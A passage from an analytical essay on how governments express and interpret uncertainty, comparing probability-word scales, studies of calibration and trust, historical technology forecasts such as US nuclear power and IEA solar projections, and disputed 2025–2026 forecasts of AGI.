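| Chances about even, 40–60% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
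| Probable, 63–87% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
| – | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Almost certain, 87–99% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain, 99–100% |

The American directive also allows a parallel set of terms, such as "probable" for "likely", and discourages analysts from mixing the two sets. The British scale leaves gaps between its bands and has no term for an exactly even chance. The IPCC's bands overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely".

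Consider this sentence about AI: "An attack by an AI system will cut off electricity to a large city before the end of 2028." Suppose that analysts in all four traditions put the chance at 42% (an invented figure). They would write:

- Kent: "The chances are about even that an attack by an AI system will cut off electricity..."
- United States: "It is unlikely that..."
- United Kingdom: "There is a realistic possibility that..."
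- IPCC: "It is about as likely as not that..."

A minister might move on after reading the American version but ask for a plan after reading the British one. The British wording also puts an adjective in front of "possibility", which Kent wanted to forbid, although the Yardstick at least gives the phrase a defined range.

### Likelihood and confidence

All three modern systems separate the probability of an event from how well supported that probability is. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads but have very little confidence in a 50% estimate for the attack on the city.

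British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the available information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. American analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The rule prevents sentences such as "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", in which a hurried reader may notice only one of the two judgements.

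IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding on a five-level scale, from very low to very high. They first judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. More of either generally means more confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading a confidence level as a probability, and expect authors to give the probability of an event only when confidence in it is high or very high. If authors know the direction of an effect but not its size, they give a confidence level where they can, but no probability. If the underlying processes are poorly known, they give neither, and instead report the evidence and agreement and explain what drives the outcome. They are not allowed to use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

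The IPCC would therefore probably give no odds in its version of the AI sentence. It would write "limited evidence, low agreement" and explain what would make an attack more or less probable. American analysts have less room to decline, because ODNI tells them not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. Kent describes the pressure behind such a rule, recalling that officials asked analysts what they were being paid for when they said something was impossible to estimate. An estimate is more useful to a general who has to move troops next week, because the general will act on some probability anyway and the analyst's is probably better. A government planning over decades can do more with an account of what nobody knows.

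Analysts often depart from the official scales. Dhami (2018) found that they use a wide variety of phrases, leave out some of the official ones and may use others in ways that don't match the scales. Critics have complained of the same inconsistency at the IPCC, according to *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three of the panel's special reports.

### How readers interpret the words

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a test of whether the public understands the IPCC's scale. Budescu and his colleagues collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Each participant read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and estimated the intended probability, with a lower and an upper bound. One randomly chosen group could consult the IPCC's table, while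 another saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority took a "very likely" heatwave sentence to mean a probability of around 70%. Those readers thought the claim was at least three times as likely to be wrong as the IPCC intended. Having the table available didn't prevent the mistake, but printing the numbers in the sentence doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms and made readings more alike across languages.

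Budescu would also redraw the bands to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new cut-off points from the American responses and tested them on the Australian and British ones. About 40% of estimates fell within the new bands, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Part of that gain is automatic, because the researchers fitted the bands to people's answers, and most estimates still fell outside them. Printing the numbers seems the better remedy, because it doesn't depend on readers agreeing on what "likely" means.

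Mastrandrea and colleagues note evidence that people also interpret a probability term differently depending on how severe the outcome would be. If a report on AI calls both a delay in productivity gains and a catastrophe "unlikely", readers may take the word to mean a different probability in each case.

### Whether a range costs trust

Officials sometimes resist publishing ranges because they fear the public will see uncertainty as incompetence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total and a field experiment with 1,531 on the BBC News website.

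In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the central estimate. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for an unemployment estimate of 1,484,000. A third group saw the estimate with a verbal warning that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

| What readers saw | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
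|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Psychologists often measure such differences with *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the answers. The verbal warning cut trust in the number by a *d* of 0.75 and trust in the writers by 0.28. The numerical range had a *d* of 0.17 for trust in the number, too small to distinguish reliably from zero, and almost no effect on trust in the writers. A second experiment also found lower trust in the number after a verbal warning and no significant loss after a range, but neither format reduced trust in the source. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics and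 found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but not in its source.

These results weaken the usual excuse for withholding a range. The verbal warning also didn't indicate how far off the estimate might be, so its poor results aren't evidence against a term with a defined meaning, such as "likely (55–80%)". A small loss of trust in an uncertain number may be sensible, since the number carries less information.

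The experiments tested only uncertainty about present or past facts, and the unemployment range extended less than 5% on either side of the estimate. They did not test a forecast such as one that AI might add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. People may react differently to a range that wide, or to one about the future.

### Whether readers use the width

In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues also varied the width of the range. Some participants saw a range half as wide as the original, and others saw one twice as wide. This fourfold difference had no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. Participants had little context for judging what counted as a wide range for unemployment, which may explain the result.

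Policymakers seem to have a similar weakness. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), the economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments on how policymakers, practitioners and researchers in international development respond to evaluations of aid programmes. Participants gave too little weight to the width of the confidence interval around a result, which the economists call variance neglect, and updated more on good news than on bad.

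To see what this costs, suppose an official thinks that AI will add 0.1 points a year to growth, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and then reads a study that estimates 0.5. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the official should move towards the study's figure by a fraction

w = 0.2² / (0.2² + s²)

where s is the study's standard error. For a precise study with s = 0.1, w is 0.8 and the new estimate is 0.42. For an imprecise one with s = 0.4, w is 0.2 and the new estimate is only 0.18. An official who ignores the width would move equally far in both cases. Publishing the range would then have satisfied a duty of openness and left the decision no better. The evidence from Vivalt and Coville concerns aid programmes with measured results, though, and officials might treat a speculative estimate about AI with more suspicion.

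### How well calibrated officials are

Even a well-understood term is of little use if the official who chose it is badly calibrated. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports the largest public test of officials' calibration, a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. All were attending a Canadian, Norwegian, American or NATO defence college that ran the survey as part of its core curriculum, and in most groups more than 90% took part. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of more than 63,000 judgements. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO members together spend more on defence than the rest of the world. Others were short-range forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

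When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated more probable were true more often, but overconfidence cancelled out what this knowledge added to their scores. By Friedman's calculation, 96% of them would have scored better by expressing less certainty in every answer.

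The officials were still overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Friedman had some participants answer with terms from an American intelligence scale, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. Budescu's readers, who took "very likely" to mean about 70%, misread the IPCC, but a similar discount would have brought them closer to the truth if these officials had been the writers. Readers can't know how much to discount a writer's judgments without a record of how accurate that writer has been.

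Officials also tended to give too high a probability to whatever statement they were shown. Friedman showed one half of a group a statement and the other half its opposite, for example that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, or the reverse. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. A minister who asks only "Will AI cause mass unemployment?" may therefore get a higher estimate than one who asks for the chances of several outcomes side by side.

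The results of studies of real intelligence forecasts differ from Friedman's and from one another. He recounts that David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat and found them systematically *under*confident. Nicholas Miller found that 199 American judgements on nuclear proliferation were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found a mix of overconfidence and underconfidence in 99 American forecasts.

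The Canadian forecasts came from an analytic process, while Friedman's officials answered quickly and alone. The difficulty of the questions may matter too, since psychologists have long found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The Canadian study covers one office and one region, and Friedman's covers many countries but measures intuition, so neither result would justify a rule that governments should move every official estimate towards 50%.

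Friedman gave a random group of officials about two minutes of reading on how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), almost entirely because they were more cautious. They still did worse than someone who answered 50% every time, and a single survey can't show whether the improvement lasts. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling all analysts to beware of overconfidence could make them underconfident, because a correction has to be based on the direction and size of the existing bias. Friedman's training met that condition, since he had measured the bias in similar people on similar questions.

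No such measurement exists for transformative change. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of predictions about COVID-19, links calibration to the frequency and type of feedback people get. An official who estimates the chance that AI will replace most office work by 2040 may never make a comparable estimate again. In *Uncertainty and political elites' behavior*, Vis and van der Veen (2025) distinguish resolvable uncertainty, which more information removes, from radical uncertainty, which remains however much anyone learns. They find little research on how politicians behave under radical uncertainty. Friedman's factual questions all had answers that someone could look up. His participants did even worse on forecasts, though those questions may have been harder. These results are a reason to distrust confident claims about AI,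 but they can't be used to work out how likely a claim about 2040 is to be true when an official is 90% sure of it.

### Disagreement in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is an assessment for governments by more than a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its February 2026 edition describes three broad possibilities for AI capabilities up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy run short. It could continue at about its present rate. Or it could speed up sharply, for example if AI begins to accelerate AI research. The report treats all three as plausible and gives no probabilities. On employment, it reports that economists disagree about how large the effects will be, and it notes where evidence is missing.

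Leaving out the probabilities is defensible by the IPCC's standard, because the processes are poorly understood and the experts disagree. The passage on capabilities also follows the standard's guidance for such cases by naming the causes that would lead to each path. "Economists disagree" is less informative, because a minister can't tell from it whether the profession is split evenly or nine to one, or whether the evidence is thin or contradictory. Commissioning more studies is an obvious response to thin evidence, but another study may not settle anything if good ones already contradict each other.

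Leaving out probabilities lets experts sign the same text when they would never agree on a figure. It also keeps readers considering several outcomes, which Friedman recommends as a guard against focusing on only one, and it avoids producing a number that people will repeat without its caveats. Kent describes intelligence staff who had to estimate how a rival power would divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. They printed an instruction in red over the tables never to use them without the accompanying warnings.

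The drawback is that readers supply their own probabilities, as Kent's planner did with "serious possibility". One minister may treat the three paths as equally likely, and another may plan for the middle one because it looks moderate. Neither can tell whether the chance of a sharp acceleration exceeds 20%, the point at which a safeguard that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 5 breaks even. No one will be able to score the passage in 2030 either, because the three paths cover almost everything that could happen. The writers will have been right whichever path occurs, and will learn nothing about their calibration.

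A partial answer would be to publish bounds where the authors can agree on them. If all of them put the chance of a sharp acceleration at 5% or more, that would justify a safeguard that is worthwhile at 1% or above, but it wouldn't settle whether to adopt one that is worthwhile only at 20% or above. The authors could also publish the spread of their individual estimates. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that IPCC authors write down their own views before a group discussion, because groups tend to converge and become overconfident. A statement that 60 of 100 contributors put the chance below 10% and 15 put it above 50% (invented figures) would be far more informative than "experts disagree", and nobody would have to endorse a number they didn't believe. Journalists would probably report the average anyway, and publishing the figures wouldn't make them better calibrated. But if the authors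 added a few forecasts that could be checked within a year or two, readers could start to build a record of the authors' accuracy.

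## Forecasts of technological change that were held too confidently

Unlike predictions about AI in 2040, many forecasts about earlier technologies can now be checked. The famous ones are mostly famous because they failed, so they can show how a confident forecast goes wrong and what the consequences are, but not how often this happens. Estimating how often requires checking every item on a whole list of old predictions.

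### Checking whole lists of predictions

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, based on work at the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. It listed one hundred technical innovations that they thought "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) assessed the list using ratings from a panel of technologists and futurists, who judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. A reviewer for Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, thought Albright's method reasonable.

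American intelligence analysts now use "very likely" for probabilities of 80% to 95%. Kahn and Wiener had no such standard, but even if they meant only 80%, their Brier score would have been 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34 if exactly half of the forecasts had come true. Fewer than half did, so the real score must be worse. Like the NATO officials Friedman surveyed, they would have scored better by answering 50% to everything, which gives a score of 0.25.

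The list contains only things that Kahn and Wiener expected to happen, so it can reveal innovations that came late or never came, but not those that nobody on the project thought of. It is therefore poor evidence that forecasters generally expect too much change.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions about technology from that period with what followed, and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more or less accurate than predictions of change, so scepticism wasn't a safe default. General technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field didn't improve it at all. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. That last result matters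 most to a finance ministry, which is more concerned with AI's effects on wages and tax receipts than with its capabilities.

Neither study's success rate can be applied directly to AI, because forecasts differ in how bold they are, and a list of more cautious predictions would have scored better. Still, the two studies covered different periods and both found success rates below one half. An official who hears that an innovation is "very likely" within thirty years therefore has good reason to start nearer to even odds and ask what evidence justifies going higher.

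Albright suggests one kind of evidence: a sustained trend in an underlying technology, with rising capability and falling cost feeding further innovation. This advice is sensible but easier to follow in hindsight. In 1970, nuclear power looked to many people like such a technology.

### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency responsible for developing nuclear power, estimated that the United States would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt. Gielecki and Hewlett, in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, an article for the government's Energy Information Administration, put actual capacity in May 1994 at 99 gigawatts. No utility had ordered a new plant since 1978.

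The AEC forecast a range, but even its low end was more than eight times the capacity that existed six years before the target date. The range looked like a generous allowance for uncertainty because its high end was nearly twice its low end.

The forecast had evidence behind it. Utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. At that rate, they would have ordered about 830 in all by 2000, close to the bottom of the AEC's range. But reactors take years to build, so even the low end of the range required orders to speed up.

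The orders were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because Westinghouse and General Electric had agreed to sell a number of early plants at fixed prices and absorbed large unexpected costs in building them. A utility buying on those terms learned little about what a reactor really cost. Meanwhile, a table from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, shows that forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980 rose from 40 gigawatts when made in 1962 to 151 when made in 1971. The agency thought that better designs and a series of successful stations might explain the rise. By 1974 the forecast had fallen to 102 gigawatts, so extrapolating the earlier rise would have been a mistake.

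Official forecasters did lower their estimates for 2000. *Expansion Potential for Existing Nuclear Power Station Sites* (Cope and Bauman, 1977) lists several revisions by the AEC and by the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which took over the AEC's development work in 1975. *The Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor* (1982), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, includes a later revision.

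| Forecaster and date | Capacity expected in 2000 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1972 | 825–1,500 GW | Gielecki and Hewlett |
| AEC, 1974 | 850 GW in the low case | Cope and Bauman |
| ERDA, 1975 | 625 GW in the low case | Cope and Bauman |
| ERDA, by 1977 | 380–620 GW | Cope and Bauman |
| Department of Energy, by 1982 | About 145–185 plants | GAO |

ERDA's high case in 1977 was below its low case from about two years earlier. Forecasters were learning, but from 1975 onwards the low end of each new forecast was well below the low end of the one before. A reader in 1975 could have noticed that the estimates were falling fast and treated the latest range as provisional. Even the low end of the 1982 estimate, made after a decade of bad news, was almost 50% above the 1994 figure.

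GAO blamed slow growth in electricity demand, utilities' poor finances, the high capital cost of reactors and the lack of agreement on what to do with radioactive waste. Only some of these causes concern nuclear technology. An engineer who understood reactors perfectly could have missed the slowdown in electricity demand, which may partly explain why Wise found that specific expertise didn't help.

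The forecasts influenced at least two large spending programmes. Reactors need enriched uranium, and in 1974 the AEC stopped taking new orders because customers had already committed to buy so much. The following year Congress authorised more enrichment capacity at Portsmouth, Ohio, because officials expected demand to exceed supply by the early 1980s. According to GAO's *Issues Concerning The Department Of Energy's Justification For Building The Gas Centrifuge* (1982), the extra demand never appeared. Utilities in America and elsewhere cancelled or deferred reactors, and foreign suppliers took much of the remaining market. In 1981 the government's three existing enrichment plants ran at about 40% of capacity. The new plant was meant to cost $7 billion. The Department of Energy cancelled it in 1985 after spending $2.8 billion (Pike, *Portsmouth OH*, 1997).

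GAO's audit is a good example of how to question a forecast before the outcome is known. The department expected to supply fuel for 266 gigawatts by 2000. GAO thought 184 to 217 gigawatts more realistic, and the existing plants could supply 240. Even if demand reached 217 gigawatts, enrichment over 31 years would cost $59.5 billion with the new plant and $58.7 billion without it. GAO warned that this 1.3% difference could easily be an artefact of the assumptions.

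GAO also compared the 12 to 14 years needed to bring a reactor into service with the roughly 10 needed for an enrichment plant. If utilities began ordering reactors again, the government could wait for those orders before building an enrichment plant and still have the fuel ready. By 1982 at least, officials could have based the decision on reactors under construction and largely ignored forecasts for 2000.

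The second programme was to develop the breeder reactor, which makes new fuel from the part of natural uranium that ordinary reactors can't use. Breeders are attractive if a huge fleet of ordinary reactors is about to run short of uranium. The government spent about $6 billion on the programme from 1966 to 1981. Using the lower forecasts, GAO found enough domestic uranium to last well past 2020, and the Department of Energy's own study estimated that breeders would become economical between 2025 and 2035. GAO nevertheless advised Congress against ending the programme, arguing that nobody could see that far ahead. The advice may have been reasonable, but uncertainty of this kind can justify continuing almost any research programme, so it can't determine how much to spend on one.

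### The internet and the power grid in 1999

On 31 May 1999, *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reprints the article with the argument that followed, and *The Computer and the Dynamo*, in *American Scientist*, gives its main calculation. Huber and Mills counted at least 100 million nodes on the internet, each using hundreds to thousands of kilowatt-hours a year, and arrived at 290 billion kilowatt-hours, or about 8% of American electricity demand. Adding computers that weren't connected brought the total to 13%. They called it "reasonable to project" that computing would use half the grid's electricity within a decade.

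Dividing the total by the number of nodes gives 2,900 kilowatt-hours a year each, or a continuous draw of about 330 watts. The figure includes each machine's share of the equipment behind it, but a reader could have done this division and seen that the total depended on an average that engineers could measure.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, checked Mills's estimate within seven months. In *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'*, a memo on the longer study behind the article, Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999) replaced his assumptions with measured data where they had it. This cut his estimate of internet-related electricity use from 8% of national demand to about 1%. According to the laboratory, some individual items were too high by more than a factor of ten.

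Correcting the starting point makes the projection far less plausible. Computing's share of electricity use would have to grow by about 14% a year to go from 13% to 50% in ten years, which is fast but not absurd. The internet's share would have to grow by 48% a year to go from 1% to 50% in the same time.

The original claim was worded less firmly than its headline, and it became firmer as people repeated it. When the writer for American Scientist searched for the 8% figure, he found plenty of references, all of which traced back to Huber and Mills. A policymaker who saw the figure in several places might have counted each as separate support. The projection's time frame also changed, from one decade in the article to two in the description by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2001).

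Mills wrote the study for the Greening Earth Society. According to RMI, an institute co-founded by his opponent Lovins, an association of coal-burning power companies funded the society. That funding is a reason to check the study's arithmetic, which was wrong regardless of who paid for it. The study served as an argument for building coal-fired power stations, but it is harder to show that it led anyone to build a particular one.

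Mills has had defenders. Ten years later, Lewis (2009) asked in *Mark Mills*, a post on a free-market energy blog, whether Mills had been a prophet after all, since electronic devices had continued to spread. Correctly predicting that computers would use more electricity is a much smaller achievement than correctly predicting that they would use half the grid's electricity, and a utility needs to know the amount to decide how many power stations to build.

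### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, made the opposite mistake. Governments and investors widely use the projections in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Jonathan Koomey, who had corrected Mills, discusses a graph by his colleague Auke Hoekstra. Each edition's New Policies Scenario, which most readers then treated as the central one, showed the world installing roughly the same amount of solar capacity every year from then on. Installations then rose, and the next edition showed another flat line starting from the higher level.

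A forecast that annual installations will stay flat can easily look like a forecast of healthy growth, because total capacity still rises. Suppose, for illustration, that the world installs 40 gigawatts this year. Over the next ten years, it would add 400 gigawatts if annual installations stayed the same, but about 1,660 if they grew by 25% a year. The two paths differ by only 10 gigawatts after the first year, so a single year's error looks minor.

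A later study compared the scenarios in every edition of the IEA's World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022 with actual outcomes. pv magazine reports that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for renewable electricity, and especially solar, were largely too low. The comparison is useful because it covers more than the IEA's worst forecast. The IEA's methods worked for total demand, which changes slowly, but failed for solar, which was growing exponentially from a small base.

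*IEA World Energy Outlook* (2020), a review by researchers at the University of Technology Sydney, found the IEA too optimistic about nuclear power and described a consistent bias towards futures that disturbed the fossil fuel industry as little as possible. One-sided errors fit that description, but they would also fit a model built on the cautious assumption that next year will resemble this one.

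The IEA responds that it doesn't make forecasts, as Carbon Brief's *'Profound shifts' underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook* notes. Its scenarios show what would follow from a given set of policies. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) defends its current-law baseline in much the same way, and the defence has some force. If governments adopt new solar subsidies after publication, the scenario hasn't failed, because it didn't assume those subsidies.

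A conditional forecast such as "if policies stay as stated, installations will stay flat" can still be wrong. If manufacturers make panels cheaper and people buy more of them under the existing policies, the IEA has misjudged the technology. To separate that error from the effect of policy changes, someone would have to rerun an old scenario with the policies that governments actually adopted and see how much of the error remained. Even without that test, the IEA should have responded to repeated misses in one direction by changing the slope of its projections as well as the starting point. The Office for Budget Responsibility similarly kept forecasting a recovery in productivity that did not arrive.

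The "scenario" label also does little for readers who need a forecast. A ministry deciding how much grid to build for solar farms has to assume some amount of solar power, and if the best-known source offers a scenario with no probability attached, many readers will treat it as the likely path. If that scenario underestimates solar, the country builds too little transmission and too much of whatever it chooses instead. This mistake is expensive but easy to overlook, because cancelled plants don't lead to public hearings.

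### Electricity for data centres

Electricity planners now face a version of the 1999 question because companies want to build large data centres for AI. Developers apply to the grid operator to connect a site of a given size by a given year, and the operator can add up the applications, so planners rarely have to rely on a magazine article.

The total power requested in grid connection applications is a poor forecast of what developers will build. One company may apply in several places, intending to build wherever it gets a connection first. Applying early secures a place in the queue, so where applications cost little, even a doubtful project is worth entering. Some applicants have neither finance nor a customer. Suppose a region has applications for 30 gigawatts (all figures here are invented). If developers have entered each project at three sites, there are only 10 gigawatts of separate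 projects. If half of those find finance, and the finished sites draw 70% of the power requested for them, the grid has to supply 3.5 gigawatts, or about 12% of the total. If nine in ten find finance, it has to supply 6.3 gigawatts, so how much to discount the total is also uncertain.

The AEC's full order book for uranium enrichment in 1974 is a closer precedent than the internet scare. In the internet scare, Mills misjudged how much electricity computers were already using, which engineers could measure. The AEC's customers had made firm commitments, but the government's enrichment plants were running at 40% of capacity seven years later because the customers' plans had changed.

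How much to build depends on the cost of being wrong in each direction. Let *c* be the cost of a gigawatt that nobody uses and *m* the cost of a gigawatt that is missing when someone needs it. Adding capacity pays as long as the chance that demand will exceed it is greater than

c / (c + m)

If a missing gigawatt costs three times as much as an unused one, the grid should have enough capacity that demand has only a 25% chance of exceeding it. That capacity is well above the median demand forecast, so a planner can reasonably build more than they expect the region to need. If an unused gigawatt costs three times as much as a missing one, the planner should accept a 75% chance of a shortfall.

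Building too much and building too little hurt different people. When a utility builds lines and power stations for a data centre that never opens, it may recover the money through other customers' bills. In that case *c* is close to zero for the utility and the developer, so both have a reason to favour high forecasts. GAO made a similar point about the Portsmouth plant, whose cost would in the long run fall on the utilities that bought enrichment. When a utility builds too little, developers lose time and sales, and other customers may face higher prices or a less reliable supply.

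A regulator can make the developer bear more of *c*, for example by requiring a deposit, or by making it pay for most of the capacity it reserves even if it doesn't use it. An application then becomes better evidence of a real plan. But a small firm with a sound project may be less able to afford the deposit than a large firm with a speculative one.

Waiting for construction to start is also harder for electricity planners than it was for uranium enrichment. An enrichment plant took less time to build than the reactors it served, so the government could wait until reactors were under construction before building one. A data centre can often be built faster than the power stations and transmission lines it needs. A planner who waits for its construction to start may be several years late, so planners have to act on some forecast of demand.

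### Two opposite claims about AGI in 2025

On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued: "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She argued that the next budget would need to respond fast because nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the budget period. Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* quotes these remarks.

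More than 70 scientists asked European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to withdraw a statement about AI, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. Their letter, reproduced by the blogger peberanek (2025) in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, says that after a lengthy process the Commission disclosed that she had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

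Those three run companies that sell AI or the chips it needs. Their views are evidence, because they know things about coming products that outsiders don't, but a government that consults only them gets a one-sided sample. The latest AI Impacts survey available at the time gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task. "Approaching human reasoning" is a much lower standard, but given the 21-year gap, the forecast should at least have been qualified with "some experts think".

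The letter faults the executives' statements for lacking "empirical evidence and formal proof", but no forecast about next year can be formally proved. Evidence that a speaker profits from a prediction also doesn't show that the prediction is false.

As of October 2026, whether von der Leyen was right depends on what she meant. AI systems can complete some software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. Some AI researchers say that AGI already exists, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which uses a demanding definition, puts the chance of AGI by 2050 below 50%. Her statement was far too confident if read strictly, though on a looser reading it has held up better than its critics would have expected. Because of this ambiguity, the Commission cannot use the forecast to find out whether its sources were reliable.

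She also didn't need the date to argue for a flexible budget. A 20% chance that AI transforms the economy before a multi-year budget ends is reason enough to make the budget adaptable, and her own remark that nobody could know where innovation would lead was a better argument for that than the date. A forecast like this matters more for other policies. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argue that similar speculation is built into the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap in capability. Unlike a flexible budget, an expensive commitment to particular computing facilities depends on that expectation being right.

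A few months after the speech, the mood had changed. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, reports that Altman had written confidently about building AGI in January but by August was saying that the term wasn't useful. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, wrote in a post that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* quotes the post and argues against it.

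One weak release can't prove that. Suppose someone gave AGI within three years a probability of 20%, and thought a disappointing flagship model half as likely in a world where AGI was that close. If the chances of such a release were 30% in that world and 60% otherwise, the new probability would be

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.11

or 11%. That is a real change, and someone who had been sure of AGI by 2026 should have changed their mind by more. To bring the probability down to 1%, though, the disappointment would have to be about 25 times less likely in the world where AGI was near. Companies botch launches for many reasons, so it is hard to defend a ratio like that. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* made roughly this argument at the time. The launch had gone badly, but it included at least two models that were the best of their kind, and the essay warned that Washington might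 draw the wrong conclusion.

The word "imminent" caused another problem. The essay that quotes Krishnan criticizes people for ruling out AGI in the very near term and then making policy as though it were decades away. The near-term claim may well have been correct in 2025, but it gives almost no support to the claim that AGI is decades away.

President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety testing on the first day of his second term, months before GPT-5, so Krishnan's post alone does not explain the administration's lax policy. But the administration's view changed in 2026, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to develop cyberattacks well enough to worry national security officials. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to 120.

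Mythos is very good at finding security flaws, but that doesn't make it AGI, so it doesn't refute Krishnan. It does show that "Is AGI imminent?" was a poor question to base safety policy on, because a government could have correctly answered no and still been unprepared for a model its own officials considered dangerous.

### The recent record of AI forecasters

Professional forecasters have recently erred in both directions. The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies reach AGI in 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the scenario, calls it a work of fiction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he reports that one of the scenario's creators later moved the date back and that Krishnan was annoyed at having been misled.

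The scenario's timeline has been postponed, but that doesn't show it was wrong. The year 2027 hasn't happened yet, and forecasters should change their dates when they get new evidence. In April 2026, after the postponement, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, moved his median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That is still too late for the scenario's schedule. His revisions also suggest how wide his range should be. If a forecaster's median can shift by more than a year in a few months, it would be unwise to build a plan that works only if the current median is right.

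The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted progress that was too slow on at least one measure, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. Less than three weeks after their survey opened in April 2026, METR posted a result that already covered about 84% of the increase the median expert predicted for the rest of the year. One strong model can produce such a jump, and a pause can follow, so this does not prove a lasting bias.

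The forecasts concern different things, so these errors don't cancel out. The experts were predicting a score on a defined set of tasks. *AI 2027* described what companies and governments would do with such systems and how quickly the consequences would follow. If Wise's finding carries over to AI, forecasts of these responses and consequences will usually be less accurate than forecasts of capabilities. A budget office could therefore have good reason to think the experts' estimates of AI capabilities are too low, and still have little idea whether its own estimate of AI's effect on growth should be higher.

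## Scenarios and risk registers

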